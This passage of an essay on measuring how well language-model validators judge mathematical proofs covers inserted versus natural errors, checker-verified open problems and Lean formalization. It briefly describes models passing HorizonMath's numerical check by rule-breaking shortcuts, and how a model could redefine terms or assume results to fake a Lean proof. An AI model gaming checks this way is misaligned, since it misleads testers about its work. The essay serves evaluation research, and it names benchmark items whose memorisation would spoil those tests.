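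The correct items should go through the same editing. If a model rewrites one paragraph of each proof to insert an error, it should also rewrite one paragraph of each correct proof without changing the mathematics. Otherwise a validator could learn to reject whatever looks edited. The validator should judge the correct and incorrect versions of a proof in separate runs, since seeing both together would reveal that one is false.

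### Detection rates for inserted and natural errors

Inserted errors, like errors seeded in software, are a good guide only if they are about as easy to catch as natural errors, the mistakes people and models really make. The available detection rates come from separate studies with different papers, models and scoring rules, so they allow only a rough comparison.

In an early experiment in 2024, Liu and Shah inserted one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

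*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on natural errors. Its collection, SPOT, has 91 errors in 83 papers from 2024 or later. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, 59 through corrections and 32 through retractions. Models had to list all the errors they could find in a paper and say where they were. OpenAI's o3 did best of ten models but found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it alleged matched a known one.

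Many of SPOT's errors are duplicated images or inconsistent data. o3 did much better on the 37 errors in equations and proofs, finding 62.6% of them in at least one of four runs. More recently, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, all from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single run. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and has separate agents check each one, found 89.7%.

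| Errors | System | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 13 inserted, computer science | Language models in 2024 | 54% |
| 91 natural, all fields and types | o3, one run | 21% |
| 37 natural, equations and proofs | o3, any of four runs | 63% |
| 29 natural, equations and proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one run | 55% |
| The same 29 | Google's tool | 90% |

The first two rows suggest that natural errors are harder to find, but the last two show that newer systems can find most of them in mathematics. Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader than Son and colleagues, so some of the improvement since o3 comes from the scoring. The 95% interval around the 90% figure is wide, at about 73% to 98%. Part of Google's tool can search the web, where withdrawal notices are public, so it may not have found every error by reading the paper.

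None of these figures converts directly into f. If o3 found 21.1% of the 91 errors and 6.1% of its error reports were correct, it reported about 315 errors, or nearly four per paper. A validator that rejected every paper in which o3 reported an error would probably have rejected most of the 83 papers. Its f would look very low, even though it had found only about a fifth of the real errors.

A withdrawn mathematics paper by Petersen and Tommasi had a gap in the core arguments for two of its theorems, which undermined most of the paper. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported errors only in Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect, and an expert found that those reports were wrong. A test that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would have counted both models as right. Testers therefore need to check the reason for a rejection as well as the verdict.

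A list of natural errors is also rarely complete. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* treats its count of false alarms as an upper limit, because a verifier may find a real error that the author never noticed or mentioned. Son and colleagues count every unlisted error as a false alarm, though in their case studies experts found only one real error missing from the list, a mistaken unit.

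### Why inserted errors may be easier to find

An editor who inserts an error usually changes one passage and leaves the rest correct, so a validator can spot the error because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. If the tester who edited the √12 proof had changed only the first step to "12 divides a" and left "a = 3c" in the next line, the mismatch would have given a validator reason to recheck the step. Someone who makes a real mistake builds the later steps on it, so those steps are consistent with it.

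The editor also has to be certain that the new step is wrong, which favors steps that are easy to understand. Real mistakes tend to occur where the author was least sure of the argument, and First Proof's referees found AI solutions least detailed at those points. Published mistakes have also survived the author's own checks and often a referee's.

Evidence from real errors supports part of this explanation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested how well models find mistakes in problems that people had translated into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The models were far more reliable at finding mismatches visible on the page, such as a wrong definition, than at noticing when a translation had lost the intended meaning.

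A simple mistake can be hard to notice inside a long argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation. Testers who insert an error into a three-line proof may therefore learn little about how a validator handles the same error in a long one.

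Newer methods try to make inserted errors more like real ones. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) takes faulty Lean proofs and adds comments that defend the wrong step. For *FLAWS* (2025), models listed a paper's main claims, then inserted errors that undermined them, in wording that fit the surrounding text. But FLAWS also requires each error to be detectable from the text alone, which excludes quoting a real theorem with the wrong conditions, a mistake that both Aletheia and the First Proof systems made.

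Inserted errors are not always easy for models to assess. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors by hand into correct solutions to six olympiad problems, aiming for particular grades from 0 to 7. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions and agreed with each other better than any of 20 models agreed with them. Grading on an eight-point scale is harder than accepting or rejecting a solution, but this still suggests that a careful editor can produce errors that challenge current models.

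### What editing fixes and what it leaves

Altering a problem stops a validator from getting the right verdict by recalling the exact answer, but it doesn't make the problem unfamiliar. When Huang and colleagues used their altered problems as search queries, an ordinary similarity search nearly always ranked the original first, even for the versions that needed a new method. A validator may recognize the original just as easily and start from its known solution, but an open problem has no known solution to start from.

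Memorization can even help a validator reject false theorems. A validator that has memorized the fact that the olympiad polynomial must have a nonreal root can reject the altered statement without reading the proof. Its f on such items would then be too low. Petrov and colleagues reduced this risk by using problems from 2025, and MathArena reduces it by using papers from the previous month, but the protection lasts only until models train on that material.

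Altered problems also stay about as difficult as the originals. An altered olympiad problem is still roughly an olympiad problem, and a slightly changed lemma from a paper still needs methods the field already has. Editing may leave traces too, such as an oddly specific condition or a sudden change of style. The earlier classifier test for planted and open problems would work equally well for edited and unedited ones.

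The labels need checking too. Ospanov and colleagues also had a model insert errors, and in a sample of 50, the intended grade matched the experts' grade exactly in 67% of cases and was within one point in 83%. As with Humanity's Last Exam, bad labels are more common among items that models get wrong. MathArena selected 24 competition problems that the best models could not solve, and half of them proved faulty on closer checking.

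### The case for edited items

Editing is useful mainly because it changes one thing at a time. A real wrong proof differs from a correct one in length, style, author and much else, whereas the two √12 proofs differ only in the faulty argument. If a validator accepts the correct answer to 90 of 100 original problems but to only 60 of the same problems with new numbers, memory is the most likely explanation for most of the difference. The testers would then have reason to distrust 90% as an estimate of accuracy on open problems. The 60% would be a better starting point, though probably still too high.

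Editing also lets testers control what they measure. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) generates errors of chosen types and sorts them by severity, so testers can see which ones a reviewing system misses. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserts errors into 74 papers because nobody has a complete list of the errors already in real papers.

Datasets of inserted errors can be much larger. To build SPOT, Son and colleagues had to narrow more than 27,000 reports of specific problems down to 91 errors, while FLAWS has 13,179 inserted errors in 623 papers. Errors in the same paper are not independent, but even if verdicts within a paper have a correlation of 0.2, the FLAWS errors are equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones. That is enough to measure an f of 15% to within about 1.5 percentage points, though only for inserted errors. With 20 wrong solutions from First Proof, the margin would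 be more than 15 points.

Testers could check how well a rate measured on inserted errors applies to natural ones by using papers whose later versions correct a proof. The first version contains a natural error, and the corrected version should contain none. Testers could then insert an error into the corrected proof and run the validator on each of the three versions separately. The corrected proofs would provide t, and the other two versions would provide f for natural and inserted errors in the same papers. If the validator accepted 30% of the proofs with natural errors and 10% of those with inserted errors, the rate measured on inserted errors would be far too low for real mistakes in published mathematics, and probably for mistakes in answers to open problems too.

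## Open problems whose answers a program can check

For some open problems, a program can check an answer that a model proposes, even though nobody knew an answer when the model started work. Testers can then measure t and f directly on open problems by comparing a validator's verdicts with the program's, instead of editing solved problems so that they know the right verdict in advance.

### Numbers and objects

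A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one can be very hard. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 668 rows had been the smallest unresolved size since 2005, until three people working with Anthropic's Claude announced a solution in August 2026. A program can easily check a matrix of that size by testing whether each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 positions.

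*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a collection of problems of this type. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the current one has 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration. Solving any of the other 103 requires an object that nobody has found, an object that beats the best published one, or an exact formula for a number that people can compute only as a decimal.

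One of the formula problems concerns a constant from a calculation in mathematical physics:

I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ · (2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)) dz

K and E are standard functions called complete elliptic integrals. A computer can evaluate the integral to many digits, starting with 1.77425, but the paper that introduced it gives no exact formula. A model has to submit a short Python function that returns one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro answered

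I₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two terms are about 0.92704 and 0.84721, which add up to 1.77425. The checker runs the function, compares the result with a separately computed value of the integral, and requires them to agree to 20 digits, or fewer if the reference value is less precise. GPT-5.4 Pro's formula agreed to 140.

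A wrong formula is extremely unlikely to match 20 digits by accident, but a match is not a proof. A model can also match the digits without finding a formula, for instance by writing a function that evaluates the integral numerically. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model to check that answers follow the rules. For eight of the nine models tested, this checker flagged 147 answers that had passed the numerical check, while only 43 answers from those models counted as solutions. Wang and colleagues say the checker sometimes flags answers that follow the rules and misses answers that break them.

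Labels for the formula problems therefore depend partly on another language model. To avoid this, testers can have people check the form of each matching answer, or use only problems that ask for an object, such as a Hadamard matrix.

Epoch AI, a research organization, built FrontierMath: Open Problems on the same principle. It has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program. Contributors must supply documentation and test cases for the program, among other things, according to the mathematics website 3Blue1Brown. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that Epoch runs each model four times on each problem and that a mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts in the main results.

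The checking programs can fail too. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). It later removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the program to check (Epoch AI, 2026).

Some of the problems may have no solution. Epoch puts the share at 10–40%. HorizonMath likewise asks for three 10 × 10 Latin squares with a particular relationship to one another, although nobody knows whether such a trio exists. If a problem has no solution, every answer to it is wrong, so it can help to measure f but not t.

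### Conjectures stated in Lean

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object or a number. A program can check a proof only if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean. In FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch announced in September 2026, models must write the formal proofs themselves.

Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his Erdős website. He looked for questions whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still solvable, unlike a search for an object that doesn't exist.

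A model has $300 and 72 hours of working time per conjecture. It has no internet access but can search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A program called Comparator decides whether its proof counts. Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly the testers' statement, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It then replays the proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. Without these checks, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or assume the result.

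A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to 5. One of these was Erdős-1, a 1931 conjecture about sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

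### What acceptance by Lean leaves open

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. But that statement may differ from the intended problem, and Jiang and colleagues add that acceptance does not show that the result is new or important.

Erdős-728 shows how a valid formal proof can settle the wrong statement. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The answer depends heavily on the other conditions on a and b. For example, if b may equal n, setting b = n makes the two products identical, so the gap can be any size.

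Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how the problem was solved. At the start of January 2026, the problem's wording on Bloom's website was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had translated an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro into Lean. The proof resolved one reading of the problem, but participants in the website's forum decided this was only a partial result.

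The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had now settled on. Aristotle produced a second formal proof on 6 January. It shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many examples in which the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, while a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for a fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. The upper bound on b rules out b = n. The forum accepted the second proof as a full solution.

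If testers had used the first formal proof as a label, they would have marked that answer correct, and a validator that rejected it for answering the wrong question would have seemed wrong. Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems produced many such answers.

The answer to a problem can depend on how its statement is interpreted. One part of Erdős-741 depends on what "density" means. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI system disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for another, and it remains open for a third. Long formal proofs can raise the same issue. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement behind a 230,000-line Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow faithfully represents the informal one.

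Testers can reduce this risk by having a specialist compare each formal statement with the original problem before giving it to any model. Bloom did this for the 18 statements that his team had to translate with AI. Volunteers and others had already formalized the remaining 50 in a public library. When the library had several versions of a problem, he chose the one that best represented the original.

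### Labels for informal answers

The validators studied here read ordinary prose, so Lean's result on a formal proof is only an indirect label for the written argument. The label applies if the formal proof follows the same steps. If a model repairs a faulty argument while translating it into Lean, the conclusion is true but the text the validator reads is still wrong.

A failed attempt provides even less information about the text. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, for instance because Lean's mathematical library lacks a standard theorem the argument uses. Counting every such argument as wrong would inflate the measured f, just as wrong answer keys do.

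Lean does identify one group of wrong answers with certainty. Astra's formal proofs show that Erdős-1 and another conjecture, Erdős-74, are false, so any informal proof of either must contain an error. Testers could ask several models to prove these conjectures and give the attempted proofs to a validator. The false statements in BrokenMath are altered theorems, but these are false as originally stated. A validator trained before the disproofs could not have learned that the conjectures are false.

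### The nearest existing comparisons

No published study seems to have run a language-model validator and an independent checker on the same answers to open problems. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) come close in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They tested validators on solved problems but withheld the reference solutions and any formal proof checker. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems that a validator can't reliably solve.

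Their system, OSVerify, has one component that proposes possible errors in a solution and another that decides whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The table shows f with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model. In every case the testers set the rejection threshold so that t was at least 95%. The research set contains solutions to problems from First Proof.

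| Method | f, competition problems | f, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts from one prompt | 62% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 42% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 10% | 38% |

The extra training cut f by about two thirds on the competition problems but by only a tenth on the research problems, none of which were in the training data. Someone who had seen only the competition results would have greatly overestimated how well the trained validator would do on the research problems. If 2% of the answers are correct, specialists would expect to read about 6 accepted answers for each correct one at the competition rate and about 20 at the research rate.

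Nie, Ye and colleagues used labelled solutions to find thresholds that kept t above 95%. They suggest that in practice one could use a small labelled sample or take the threshold from similar problems. For open problems without a checker, testers would usually have to take it from similar problems. That threshold may not transfer, so t might be well below 95%.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) is the other close match, although it is much smaller. It gives enough figures for a table of one validator's verdicts on 21 proofs.

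| | Accepted | Rejected or left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 11 valid proofs | 8 | 3 |
| 10 invalid proofs | 0 | 10 |

These results give estimates of 73% for t and zero for f, but the 95% intervals run from 39% to 94% for t and from zero to 31% for f. The three valid proofs that the validator did not accept relied on conventions that the text did not state.

OSVerify has also checked new results. Liu reports that it found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints by OpenAI and that experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision. Testers who independently checked only the conclusions would have labelled these papers correct and counted all 11 of OSVerify's rejections as errors. Testers therefore need to decide in advance whether "correct" refers to the result or the argument.

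### Running the direct test

The test would start with open problems that have reliable checkers, such as the object problems in HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems. Several models would attempt each problem and write out their reasoning and answer. The validator would read the problem and the response without access to code or the checker. The testers would record its verdict before running the checker, so that nobody could adjust the validator to fit the checker's results.

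The testers would also put solved problems of the same type through the same procedure, which would give planted and open values of t and f for the same validator and answer models. They could then use the planted values to correct the pass rate on the open problems and estimate how many answers are correct. The checker gives the true number, so they could calculate the exact error in that estimate.

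Measuring f would be fairly easy. Nine models answering 100 open problems would give close to 900 wrong answers. If verdicts on answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, the verdicts on these wrong answers would give about as much information as 350 independent ones, enough to estimate an f of 10% to within about three percentage points.

The main obstacle to measuring t on open problems is the shortage of correct answers. Testers need about 61 independent correct answers to estimate a t of about 80% to within ten percentage points. They need about 36 to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from a well-measured 80% on planted problems to 60% on open ones. According to the totals that Wang and colleagues report, the nine models gave 33 correct answers to HorizonMath's ten calibration problems but only 13 to its 103 unsolved problems, and those 13 apparently cover just six problems.

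With a correlation of 0.2, answers to six problems are equivalent to no more than 30 independent answers, however many times testers run the models. Testers would need at least 13 solved problems to reach the equivalent of 61.

The same limit applies to formal proofs, which are also expensive. Across all its attempts, Astra produced 14 verified proofs or disproofs of only five conjectures, and six of the 14 were disproofs of Erdős-74. If a validator accepted informal versions of 11 of the 14, its t would be 79%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 95% even if the 14 results were independent. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of resolving one conjecture at roughly $10,000, so 61 proofs would cost about $600,000.

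Recently solved problems could supply more. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, three other models also solved it at least some of the time, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Running the same models repeatedly on a problem like this should produce both correct and wrong answers, which are well suited to estimating t and f together.

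OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 is a much larger source. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release and that OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen within days. Manuscripts with a complete formal proof could supply correct answers for a validator whose training ended before the release. But the sample would be selective, because OpenAI chose which answers to publish from about 4,000 attempted problems. The manuscripts also form only 372 families of related results. The argument for Erdős-728 likewise solved two other Erdős problems with small changes, and a validator that accepts one of these proofs will probably accept all three.

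### How far the rates would carry over

Testing a validator on open problems whose answers a program can check would remove the need to assume that its accuracy transfers from planted problems, but only for problems of that kind. The problems in HorizonMath were chosen because their answers are hard to find but easy to check. The puzzle experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that judges do better when an easy check exists. If so, f measured on these problems would probably underestimate the validator's error rate on long informal proofs, where it has to follow the whole argument.

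Withholding code from the validator addresses only part of this. A 668 × 668 matrix has 446,224 entries, and a language model validator cannot realistically compare every pair of rows by reading them, so it would have to judge the explanation of how the matrix was built. That is closer to judging a proof, but the checker labels only the matrix, not the explanation.

Conjectures stated in Lean are closer to ordinary research, but they are also a selected sample. Someone must be able to state the problem using the definitions in Lean's library, and a model must be able to formalize the proof. These requirements favor proofs that need little specialized theory. A validator may accept most correct proofs of this kind and still reject many correct proofs that use a large body of theory it handles poorly.

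The result would be more informative if the transfer assumption failed than if it held. If f doubled between solved and open problems that are otherwise alike and easy to check, testers would have good reason to distrust planted rates for long proofs too. Even if f stayed the same, it could still change on long proofs for reasons the test did not cover.

A good result on problems that a program can check would be little evidence of a validator's accuracy on questions in history or biology. Confirming who wrote an anonymous pamphlet requires documents, and confirming a claim about a protein may require an experiment that nobody has done. A validator that finds every step of the reasoning sound can still accept an answer that is wrong because a source does not exist or a cell behaves unexpectedly. Checking matrices or Lean proofs would not measure how often a validator misses invented references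 like those in the UQ answers.

Biologists could run a version of the direct test with experiments they already plan to do. Models would predict the results and explain their reasoning, the validator would accept or reject each prediction, and the laboratory would later label each prediction correct or incorrect. Those labels would be less certain than a program's because an experiment can fail or give an ambiguous result, so the laboratory would need to repeat at least the experiments whose results contradict the validator.
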